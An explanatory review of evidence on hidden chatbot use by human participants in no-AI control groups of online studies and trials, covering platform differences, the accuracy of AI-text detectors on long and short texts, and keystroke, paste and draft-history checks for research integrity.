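AI use differs most clearly between platforms. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey, with the same entry requirements, to people on Prolific and MTurk, and found rates of 8% on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. Individual participants using chatbots may not explain all of the MTurk figure. About 41% of the MTurk participants, but none of the Prolific participants, had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some MTurk accounts were coordinated. MTurk also does worst in tests for AI agents, software that completes a whole survey without a person. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*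 (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of MTurk respondents failed at least one of its tests, compared with 6% on Prolific and 2.4% of people tested in person. MTurk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its rates matter more for judging past studies than for planning new ones.

Rates of AI use also vary with the task. On Prolific, they were around a third for the summarising task, compared with 8% for Xu and Malkin's survey about drones. Summarising a medical abstract is dull and gives participants a long text to paste into a chatbot, whereas most people can say what they think of drones in a sentence. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the evidence, likewise puts reported use at close to a third in crowdwork that involves a lot of text. But participants also use AI for tasks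 that require no writing. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other short fixed responses.

Pay probably matters less than you might expect. The MTurk summarising task and Xu and Malkin's survey both paid about 15 dollars an hour, so hourly pay can't explain the gap between their results. Within Prolific, participants did use ChatGPT more in better-paid studies, but those studies may also have been harder or involved more writing. None of these studies randomly varied the pay.

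Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in AI use on Prolific over more than three years. The Prolific estimates in the table fall from about a third in 2023 to under 10% in 2025, but they come from different tasks, which could easily explain the fall. The MTurk estimates rise, but they also come from different tasks.

Asking participants not to use AI seems to help somewhat. None of the 50 people whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid it showed signs of using it, compared with four of the 50 who got no such request. That difference could be due to chance, and even if 2% of people used AI despite the request, a sample of 50 would include no cases more than a third of the time. In Shen and Tamkin's pilots, about a quarter of the control group used AI despite a stricter rule.

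Finally, researchers count different things. Xu and Malkin count anyone who had AI help with at least one open-ended answer, whether it wrote the answer or only corrected the grammar, because they can't tell the two apart. Sehgal and colleagues could read the conversations, so they left out cases where ChatGPT only edited or translated what a person had already written. This alone makes their rate lower, and the omission matters for control groups because help with expression is the most common reason people give for using AI. Rates also depend on whether researchers count people who have ever used AI in a study or those who use it in a particular one. Two-thirds of a group may have used it at least once, although hardly any of them will use it in their next study.

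Some of these estimates are best read as minimums or maximums. In the version of the 720-worker experiment without a request or obstacle, the 11% with strong signs of AI use is a minimum, because most AI use leaves no such signs. Self-reports are usually minimums too, although careless MTurk workers may tick the box without having used AI. The 31% of answers that Zhang, Katoh and Pei's detector flagged includes false positives, so it is too high unless the detector also missed a lot. The 9% from keystroke records includes people who got their answers from somewhere other than AI, but it misses any AI use that looks like normal typing. In the Argentine trial, the researchers had direct evidence of AI use for only 6% of the control group and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in word count.

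Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in the letter *Reply to Westwood*, add that estimates made before routine quality checks overstate how much AI assistance remains in a typical researcher's data, since those checks would remove some AI-assisted answers. This is a fair point about some of the higher estimates, but it applies only to researchers who run the checks. Two members of the group have had ties to Prolific, and a journal rejected the letter.

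### Classrooms, professionals and clinics

Nearly all of these estimates come from people who do online studies for money. Few studies have measured AI use in no-AI groups in classrooms, offices and hospitals, and recent trials there tend to describe how they restricted access. In *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* (2026), a trial with students learning English, the control group wrote in monitored computer labs with the internet switched off. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't eliminate students' ordinary exposure to AI at university, which could affect how students write even when they can't use AI.

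*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in which the researchers switched off the AI feature in the control group's patient-record software. They considered the risk of contamination between clinicians low because each worked alone in a consulting room. This is a good argument against spillover, but a clinician working alone can still consult a chatbot on a phone.

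Professionals don't always follow instructions about AI, even when they know researchers will see the conversation. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of how doctors should work with a chatbot on diagnoses, the researchers collected every transcript. Six of the 70 doctors departed from the procedure, for instance by pasting in only the case description when they should have included their own answers. Both groups were supposed to use AI, so this figure doesn't measure how often control groups are contaminated, but it does show that careful, highly trained participants can break a rule without any obvious wish to cheat.

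Some academics also use AI when they take part in studies. In a survey of researchers about AI use by crowdworkers, which didn't ask respondents to avoid AI themselves, nine of the 155 admitted that they had used generative AI to fill in part of it.

### Studies that never checked

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Most respondents worked on language technology, and 100 had collected free-text answers through crowdwork. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers they believed AI had written. The share was 60% among people with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience.

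Experienced researchers may have run more studies, giving them more chances to come across AI. They may also be better at spotting it, in which case some of the 56 who noticed nothing also had AI-written answers in their data. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and its respondents probably cared about the topic more than most. But among people who work with language models professionally, not noticing AI use is weak evidence that there was none.

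Researchers often relied on judgement to spot AI use. Of the 44, 28 mentioned a writing style typical of AI and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast completion, while only five had used an automated detector. Speed is a doubtful clue, because people who admitted using AI in the 720-worker experiment were about a fifth faster than the rest, but the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's surveys were, if anything, slower. Most of the 44 removed the suspect answers, labelled them or analysed them separately. Six kept at least some in their data without any special treatment, so AI-written answers can end up in published results even when a researcher has noticed them.

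Janet Xu, who worked on the survey in which 34% admitted using AI, told Zulkey in 2024 that she didn't think the problem was widespread enough to require corrections or retractions. The 1% found in the chat histories supports her view for online research as a whole, but a particular trial may be far from the average. Suppose a chatbot raises scores by six points in the essay trial, and control students who secretly use it benefit as much as the treatment group. If 1% of the control group does so, the trial will still show a gain of 5.9 points. The gain will appear to be 5.5 points at 9%, 3.9 at 35%, and about one at 84%.

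If researchers didn't check whether participants used AI, readers can still compare the study with these cases. If the data were collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, there is little to worry about. A short Prolific questionnaire from 2025 was probably affected only slightly. I would be much more doubtful of a paid writing task on MTurk from the same year, especially if the researchers found that AI made no difference.

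Researchers can sometimes check past responses for AI use, as Zhang, Katoh and Pei did with surveys that were several years old. The text alone can suggest roughly how much participants used AI, but it rarely shows for certain which of them did.

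## Can AI use be recognised from the text a participant submits?

The best AI-text detectors now make few mistakes on a few hundred words of ordinary prose. They are less dependable on the one-sentence answers that many surveys collect, and they are no help when a participant submits no prose. A detector is better at estimating how many people in a control group used AI than at identifying which people did.

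### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so after "The First World War began in" it gives "1914" a very high one. The detector runs a student's essay through such a model and averages the words' scores. Chatbots build sentences out of likely words, so their text tends to be more predictable than human writing. But people can also write predictably, especially in a formal report or in a language they are still learning. Binoculars, a free detector, tries to allow for this by using two language models. It divides the text's unpredictability by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are according to the other.

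Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on texts by people and texts by language models to tell the two apart. Veselovsky and colleagues trained theirs specifically for MTurk summaries. Companies such as Pangram and Originality.ai sell general-purpose classifiers. GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within it, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

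Either kind of detector gives a text a score and flags it as AI-written if the score is above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more AI-written text but also flags more human writing. Describing a detector's accuracy therefore takes both the false positive rate and the miss rate (the share of AI-written texts it fails to flag). The false positive rate is not enough on its own, because a detector that never flagged anything would have no false positives.

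Detectors also can't provide evidence for their results, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. They give only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage.

### Comparing answers with what chatbots write

Researchers can get closer to real evidence by asking chatbots the same question and looking for participants whose answers resemble the results. Zhang, Katoh and Pei used this method for the lower of their two estimates of AI use in surveys. In the essay trial, it would work like this:

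1. Before the trial, give the essay question to several popular chatbots, worded exactly as participants will see it, and save the answers. Zhang, Katoh and Pei used four models at five settings of randomness, which gave them 20 reference answers per question.
2. Collect answers to the same question from people who certainly had no AI, for example in a supervised pilot.
3. Convert every text into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which is software that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
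4. Compare each participant's list with each reference list using cosine similarity. This multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the lists' lengths (the square root of each list's sum of squares). The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for texts with little in common.
5. Keep each participant's highest similarity, and flag anyone above a cut-off that hardly any of the supervised answers reach.
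6. Read each flagged answer next to the reference answer it most resembles.

The results depend heavily on the similarity cut-off. At 0.7, Zhang, Katoh and Pei flagged 11% of answers from 2021, before ChatGPT, and 10% of answers from 2023 and 2024. That cut-off was useless for detecting AI use, presumably because it flagged anyone who gave a common answer. At 0.8, they flagged 1.6% of the early answers and 5.5% of the later ones. Their lower estimate of AI use came from a stricter cut-off of 0.9.

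The method suits questions that people would answer in different ways. Correct answers to a factual question will be alike whoever wrote them. The reference answers also go out of date, so they should come from models that participants could have used when they took part.

### Error rates on longer texts

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four language models. The table gives the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged and the share of AI passages that it missed. The share missed is a range because it differed between the four models.

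| Type of text | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5%, 0–0.5% | 2.4%, 0.5–5% | 1.7%, 0–1.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8%, 0–2% | 1%, 2–7% | 2.2%, 0–4.5% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0%, 0–1% | 0.5%, 0–4.5% | 0%, 0–2.1% |
| News | 460 | 0.1%, 0–0.3% | 1%, 0–1.7% | 0.3%, 0–1% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.1%, 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0%, 0% | 0.5%, 0–3.2% | 0.3%, 0–0.6% |

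These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each type of text using the same passages they tested, which a researcher with a new set of essays can't do. When Jabarian and Imas applied a cut-off of 0.5 to all the passages, Originality.ai missed between 3% and 37% of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. Pangram missed at most 3% and wrongly flagged no human passages. RoBERTa, a free classifier whose developers had trained it on text from a 2019 model, wrongly flagged 95% of human passages at that cut-off.

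Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Each detector missed at most 1% of the passages that newer models wrote from a simple prompt. Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or slightly higher here because each author supplied five passages. People can often evade detection if they try, and in Epoch AI's harder test the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of AI passages.

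Both tests used published or publicly posted writing. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on a closer match to the essay trial: essays of 250 to 500 words from applicants to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays from 2020 to 2022 as AI-written with high confidence, though applicants almost certainly wrote them without ChatGPT. Because each applicant submitted at least five essays, 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged. Similarly, in a study that asks for five written answers, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of answers will wrongly flag nearly 10% of participants if its errors are independent.

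A detector with a low error rate in one setting may have a higher one in another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a free version of Pangram's detector to wrongly flag 1% of a standard set of English texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. The company's paid detector flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from the same period. Stray text can also affect results. Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and essay questions from the applicants' files before their main analysis, which changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, mostly from AI to not AI.

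### Short answers

Short texts are harder because a score based on a few words is mostly luck. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out how much harder for detectors that average a score over the words of a text. They measure length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words. Suppose a researcher sets a cut-off on texts of length n₀ and uses it on texts of length n. If human writing has the same average score at both lengths, then:

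false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Here z is how far the cut-off lies above the human average, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens, z is 2.33. The same cut-off wrongly flags about 5% of human-written texts at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

Real detectors can err in either direction on short texts. Janga and Zhan set the detector Binoculars to wrongly flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, but at 10 tokens it wrongly flagged 29%. A simpler detector that uses only average predictability wrongly flagged 1% of human texts at 10 tokens, because the opening words of any text are hard to predict. For the same reason, it missed almost all the short AI-written texts.

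Using a separate cut-off for each text length keeps the false positive rate steady, but it doesn't make up for how little information a short text contains. With the rate held near 5%, Binoculars detected 11% of AI-written texts at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. Setting an accurate cut-off also requires many samples of human writing. When Janga and Zhan aimed for a 5% false positive rate with 100 human samples, the actual rate was usually between 2% and 10%. With 1,000 samples, it was between about 4% and 6%.

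The commercial detectors may do much better. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate was zero for most types of text and at most 2.5% for the rest, though GPTZero missed considerably more AI text than on longer passages. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages. But the test included only 160 human passages across several types of text, too few to establish a false positive rate for one-sentence survey answers.

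### Non-native writers and other languages

The widely known claim that AI detectors discriminate against non-native English writers comes from a 2023 test of seven detectors by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Liang describes in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written 61% of 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable, probably because their writers knew fewer English expressions.

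Later tests suggest that only some detectors have this fault. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. These applicants probably wrote better English than many TOEFL candidates, so the result may not hold for weaker writers. The company Turnitin reported a difference only for texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT was released. Four detectors based on simple predictability measures flagged nearly all the manuscripts, while Binoculars flagged almost none.

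Detectors still have serious problems with languages other than English. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, and one popular free detector flagged 81% of human passages as AI-written. The free Pangram model that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 36% of non-English AI-written texts, and the paid version caught 71%. There is also anecdotal evidence that detectors and human readers mistake autistic people's writing for AI. A researcher whose participants differ from those in the published tests needs to measure the false positive rate for their own participants.

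### Edited and mixed text

Editing changes detector scores even when no AI is involved. Park and colleagues compared the manuscripts with versions that professional human editors had corrected. After editing, one classifier's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while the rate for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable the text is, rose from 25% to 32%.

Participants may also write part of an answer themselves and take the rest from a chatbot. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026), 99 people wrote texts in an editor that recorded which words came from an AI assistant. GPTZero flagged 11.5% of the texts that were less than half AI-written, and Pangram flagged 15.5%. Dycke and colleagues count these flags as errors because they were looking for mostly AI-written texts. In a no-AI control group, many of the flags would be correct, since a participant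 who takes a third of an essay from a chatbot has broken the rule.

GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed", and Dycke and colleagues counted that label as a flag. Doing so would catch more partial AI use in a control group, but it also increases false positives. When Isley and colleagues counted Pangram's "mixed" labels as AI use, its false positive rate on the early essays rose from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Researchers should decide how to treat this label before they see the results.

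All these checks are based on wording, so they can't show where the ideas came from. A control student could ask a chatbot for an outline and write the essay in their own words, and a detector would probably find nothing. Another student could write a full draft and ask a chatbot to polish it. The second student would have done more of the thinking, but GPTZero could label their essay "AI written", a category that explicitly includes human text rewritten by AI.

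People may also start to write like chatbots after reading a lot of chatbot text. If so, false positive rates measured on essays from before 2022 are too low for today's participants, and we can't tell from those essays by how much. Visokay and colleagues allow for this by letting the error rates in their statistical model shift after 2021. A trial can measure the current rate more directly by having some people from the same population write on the same topic under supervision.

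### How many flagged people used AI?

Suppose the essay trial has 200 control students, and 10% of them secretly use AI. The researchers run a detector that catches 80% of users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. If only 2% of the students use AI, the same detector gives a very different result:

| | 10% use AI | 2% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used AI | 20 | 4 |
| Users flagged | 16 | about 3 |
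| Innocent students flagged | about 4 | about 4 |
| Share of flagged students who used AI | 82% | 45% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. But when few students use AI, a small error rate among the many who don't produces as many false flags as correct ones. If the researchers excluded everyone flagged in the second case, they would remove about four honest students and three AI users, and one user would probably remain.

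The best detectors have false positive rates below 2% on long English texts. At 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag about one honest student in every five such trials. Excluding flagged students is more reasonable at that rate, provided the researchers have confirmed it on similar writing. With a weaker detector, a record showing that the student pasted in the whole essay would make the case for exclusion much stronger.

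### Estimating the group's rate

The researchers can still estimate how many students used AI without knowing which ones. Let p be the true share of users, D the detection rate and A the false positive rate. The detector flags a share D of the users and a share A of everyone else, so the total share flagged, F, is:

F = pD + (1 − p)A

Rearranging the right-hand side gives F = A + p(D − A), and therefore:

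**p = (F − A) / (D − A)**

The true rate is the flagged rate minus the false positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In the first example, the detector flags 9.8% of the group, and (9.8 − 2) / (80 − 2) gives 10%. In the second, it flags 3.56%, which gives 2%. More than half of the students flagged in the second example are innocent, but the estimate is still right because it requires only the expected number of false positives. To exclude a student, researchers would need to know whether that student's flag was a false positive.

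The correction can also raise an estimate. Zhang, Katoh and Pei estimated that AI wrote about 26% of the answers in their later surveys, assuming that their detector missed none. If it caught only 80% of AI-written answers, the estimate would be 33%.

With 200 students, chance gives the 10% estimate a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. D and A may also be wrong. If the false positive rate were really 4.5%, the formula would estimate that 7% of students used AI in the first example. In the second, it would give a negative number, which would mean that false positives alone could account for all the flags. Researchers should therefore report estimates for a range of plausible error rates. Visokay and colleagues do this more formally, with a model that includes the uncertainty about their detectors in the final result. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained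 AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026.

Researchers can estimate some of these figures from the trial itself. Essays written under supervision without AI give the false positive rate. Essays by students in the treatment group who are known to have used the chatbot give a detection rate, but it may be too high, because people who use AI secretly may use less of it or rewrite more of its output.

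### What human readers add

Most people can barely recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that 1,054 participants couldn't distinguish AI-written news from human writing. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, so researchers who want human judges should recruit from this group and test the recruits first.

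Teaching experience seems to help only a little. In one study included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human ones. At those rates, lecturers judging the 200 control students in the first example would correctly flag about 11 AI users and wrongly flag about 65 honest students. Their verdicts would also be of little use for estimating the group's rate of AI use. Calculating that rate involves dividing by the gap between their detection rate and their false positive rate, which is only 21 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number magnifies errors, so the estimate would have a margin of error of more than 30 points.

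People are more useful for noticing signs of AI use that don't need a score. Zhang, Katoh and Pei found one survey answer that offered to help and asked which question the researcher meant. A chatbot had evidently written it in response to an incomplete prompt. Their similarity check alone would have passed the answer, because it looked nothing like the reference answers.

The people who mark the essays shouldn't also look for AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge the quality of 100 essays and the likelihood that AI had written them. The officers had some ability to spot essays that GPTZero had classified as AI-written, and they gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for other measures of quality. In an uplift trial, markers who did the same would penalise the treatment group, and the trial would underestimate how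 useful the chatbot is.

### When there is no prose to check

Researchers cannot tell from a single multiple-choice answer whether a person or a chatbot chose it. The same is true of a decision, such as which job applicant to hire or which treatment to give. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants on Prolific do use AI for such tasks. A long test provides slightly more evidence, because a participant might make the same unusual mistakes as a particular model, but people also share misconceptions with one another.

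Researchers can ask participants to explain their choices and check the explanations. This would catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's reasoning, but not someone who takes its answer and writes the explanation unaided.

Tools for recognising AI prose work poorly on code. Programming languages have strict rules, and there are often only a few sensible ways to write a short function, so correct solutions are predictable and similar whoever writes them. Ordinary code editors also complete names and tidy the layout, which removes some of the habits that might distinguish one programmer from another. Comments and unusual design choices may still suggest AI use, especially in a long program. For a task like Shen and Tamkin's, with a prescribed code library and a clear goal, screen recordings give much better evidence than the finished code.

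## What do keystrokes, pastes and draft histories reveal?

If participants write their answers on the researchers' own web page, the page can record how the text was entered. In the essay trial, a text that grows a sentence at a time over 40 minutes is probably the student's own work. A text that appears all at once came from somewhere else, though the record may not show whether the source was a chatbot, a website or the student's own notes.

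### What a web page can record

Researchers add a short JavaScript program to the page. It records when a participant presses a key, clicks the mouse, copies, pastes or leaves the page, and can also save a draft every few seconds. Most of these signals can also occur when the participant isn't using AI.

| Signal in the log | How AI use could cause it | How honest work could cause it |
|---|---|---|
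| Copying text from the page | Giving the question to a chatbot | Looking up an unfamiliar term |
| Pasting text | Inserting a chatbot's answer | Drafting in another program |
| Fewer key presses than characters | Inserting a chatbot's answer | Dictation or word prediction |
| Leaving the page | Opening a chatbot | Visiting a permitted website |
| A long pause | Reading a chatbot's answer | Thinking, or making tea |
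| A jump in length between drafts | Inserting a chatbot's answer | Restoring a deleted paragraph |

The program records that someone switched to another tab or window, but not what they did there. It records nothing done on a second device, such as a phone. Participants who know how these checks work can evade them, so a clean log is only weak evidence that someone worked alone.

Logs are also much less informative when the answer is a choice or a rating, because a click looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose the answer. Even written answers can leave only slight signs of AI use. In 40% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, the worker had just one exchange with ChatGPT.

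### Copying the question and pasting an answer

Xu and Malkin tested several of these signals in their survey about drones and privacy, which 250 people took in July and August 2025. There were five conditions:

| Condition | Platform | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five-minute survey, asked not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
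| Five-minute survey | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five-minute survey, pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

Xu and Malkin read through all the answers and logs, then settled on a rule for the four conditions that allowed pasting:

1. Note whenever a participant copies at least ten words of the survey.
2. Note whenever they paste at least ten words, and check whether the words came from the survey itself.
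3. Flag anyone who has both copied survey text and pasted outside text.
4. Also flag anyone who has pasted at least once for every open-ended question.
5. Also flag anyone whose pasted text includes part of a chatbot's interface, such as the label of a button.

Step 3 requires both actions because about 31% of participants copied or pasted something. Someone who copies a term to look it up, or quotes the survey in an answer, does only one. Xu and Malkin also counted people who said they had used AI, but nobody on Prolific said so, so the Prolific figures come from the logs alone.

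Tab switching was a much weaker signal. A rule that flagged anyone who left the page at least once per open-ended question agreed with the main rule for 79.9% of participants. But a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%, because most participants were not under suspicion. A better measure is the F1 score, which ignores the easy cases that both rules leave alone:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed users)

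Tab switching had an F1 score of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two published figures imply that the tab rule caught 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 153 people.

Mouse clicks didn't distinguish suspected users, who averaged 72, from everyone else, who averaged 69. Completion time didn't help either. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, but the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect the platform, since 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, compared with eight of the others.

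The main difficulty with all these results is that Xu and Malkin didn't know who had really used AI. They judged tab switching by its agreement with their own rule, which relies heavily on pasting. Some agreement was inevitable, because people usually have to leave a page to fetch text from elsewhere. They had tried to collect known cases in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 students to use a language model or not, but the students behaved unlike online participants, who often browse other websites in the middle of a survey.

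### Fewer keystrokes than the answer needs

A second kind of rule compares the amount of typing with the length of the answer. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues applied one to 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. Count the participant's keystrokes and the characters in the final answer.
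2. Flag anyone who pasted text, or whose keystroke count is unusually low for the length of the answer.
3. For each flagged person, compare the recorded keystrokes with the answer and judge whether they could have typed it.

A 300-word essay has about 1,800 characters, including spaces, so typing it takes at least that many keystrokes, and usually more because people correct themselves. If the log contains only 400, most of the essay came from somewhere else. Step 3 protects people who pasted something trivial, such as a name they didn't want to misspell.

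About 9% of participants failed this check, even though the studies had measures to deter cheating. Asher and colleagues describe their answers as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding". Some may have had another person answer for them, since the flagged participants were more than twice as likely as the rest to share a location with another participant.

Flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to lift an average performer into the top 7%. Greater ability or care alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because flagged participants were less consistent in answering questionnaire items meant to measure the same trait. If 9% of a control group gained 1.5 standard deviations from outside help, the group's average would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations.

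Asher and colleagues also simulated what happens when cheating at this level goes undetected. Measured effects shrank by 10%, and studies needed up to 30% more participants. Sehgal and colleagues give an example from the simulation where an effect of 0.40 standard deviations falls to 0.36 when 10% of participants use AI. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial that needed 100 people per group would need about 123 (100 × (0.40/0.36)²). The smaller effect therefore explains most of the 30% increase, and the rest may come from cheating making scores more variable.

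### Sudden jumps between drafts

Researchers can also look for AI use in a series of saved drafts. Cruces and colleagues did this in the Argentine trial. They followed the approach in Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 experiment in which half of 453 professionals were given ChatGPT for their writing tasks.

The Argentine trial ran from September to November 2025. Its participants, aged 25 to 45, worked on their own computers, 612 of them in the control group. The researchers told everyone twice not to consult outside sources or get help from others. Anyone who left the page saw a reminder that this was against the rules. To look for hidden AI use, Cruces and colleagues did the following:

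1. Save each participant's reply every minute.
2. Work out how many words each draft added to the one before, and keep the largest increase. If someone submits before the first draft is saved, use the length of the whole reply.
3. Take the treated participants who used the AI assistant, and find the figure that three-quarters of their largest increases exceeded. In this trial it was 75 words.
4. Flag control participants who left the page and had an increase of more than 75 words.
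5. Also flag those who left the page and whose drafts or final reply show direct evidence of AI use, such as part of a chatbot conversation.

In the treatment group, draft histories showed larger jumps in length among people who used the assistant. Their median largest increase was 198 words, compared with 28 among those who didn't use it.

In the control group, 31% of participants left the page during the task. Most of them had only small increases, much like the people who stayed, so treating everyone who left as an AI user would have flagged far too many people. Estimated AI use was slightly higher among better-educated controls (15%) than among less educated ones (11%).

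The two kinds of evidence support each other to some extent. Step 4 flagged 12% of the control group and step 5 flagged 6%, but together they flagged only 13%, so about five in six of the people with direct evidence also had a sudden increase. However, the researchers counted emojis and bullet points as direct evidence, and people sometimes use those without AI.

The true rate could be higher than 13%. Because of how the researchers chose the 75-word limit, step 4 misses a quarter of the people who use AI as the treatment group did. Correcting for that alone would raise the 12% to 16%. Secret users may also be harder to catch than treated ones, 60% to 70% of whom submitted replies copied entirely from the assistant. But the rule would wrongly flag someone who left the page to write in Word and pasted the result.

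Saving drafts more often makes jumps in length easier to interpret. A very fast typist could add 75 words in a minute, but not in five seconds. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), which reports two writing experiments on Prolific, saved drafts every five seconds while participants were active.

### Large blocks and small suggestions

In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) analysed 1,331 keystroke records of students learning to program in 2019, before AI assistants were available. Only 0.2% of the records contained an insertion of more than 100 characters, which gives a rough idea of how unusual large insertions are in honest work. The rate could be higher in an essay trial, because people writing prose may paste more often, for instance when they rearrange paragraphs.

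Davalos and Zhang compared 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, with 400 simulated cheating sessions. In the simulations, a writer pasted in nearly the whole text and then edited it lightly. A simple rule flagged any session in which more than 511 characters, roughly 85 words, appeared without a two-second pause. It caught 97% of the simulated sessions and flagged 1.7% of the real ones. A statistical model that also used pauses and other features flagged only one real session. But the simulations defined cheating mainly by pasting, so these figures don't show how well either method would catch real cheats.

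Smaller amounts of help were much harder to recognise. GPT-3's suggestions averaged 68 characters, and the writers' own bursts of typing averaged 36. The typical suggestion was longer than nearly all of the writer's own bursts in only 19% of sessions. The statistical model often confused people who had accepted several suggestions with people who had accepted few or none. Davalos and Zhang regard this as desirable, because many teachers allow such help and don't want to accuse students who use it. It is a serious gap for a no-AI control group, where accepting a few AI-written sentences breaks the rule.

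### Typing rhythm

Typing patterns can also suggest that someone is retyping an existing text. People who are copying tend to type in longer runs, with shorter pauses and fewer revisions, than people who are composing. Davalos and Zhang cite a 2024 study by Crossley and colleagues that used such patterns to separate original essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy.

Bucknell University reports similarly good results from a study by one of its researchers, even when participants paraphrased the AI's text. In several of the study's tests, human reviewers and software that examined only the finished text did little better than guessing. But the study took place under controlled conditions, so the accuracy it found may not carry over to people working at home on their own keyboards.

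The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, already looks for copy-typing. Its software analyses keystrokes and mouse data and passes suspicious cases to proctors, according to *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, 2025). Human judgement is important because confident writers can also type smoothly. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, the researchers checked how often people in the no-AI group paused or backtracked. One participant hardly did either. The researchers couldn't tell whether this person was a very confident writer or was using AI, so they paid the participant but left the story out of the results.

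### Blocking pastes instead of recording them

Because pasting is a strong sign of AI use, researchers might prefer to block it. Xu and Malkin tried this on MTurk, where they had found the most AI use. Their usual rule for detecting AI use no longer worked, so they examined each response by hand and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants had used AI. This is far below the 83.7% in their ordinary MTurk survey, but the change of method may explain some of the difference.

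The remaining answers were often poor. Xu and Malkin classed 29.4% of responses as low quality because they gave a bare "yes" or "no" to an open question or were unrelated to it. Keystroke data, which had never been missing in the other conditions, were missing from 13.7% of responses. Some participants may have interfered with the recording.

Xu and Malkin therefore recommend that researchers allow pasting and log it, though they suspect that blocking would work better on other platforms. Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting on Prolific but still received identical, nonsensical answers from a few participants that none of their checks had flagged.

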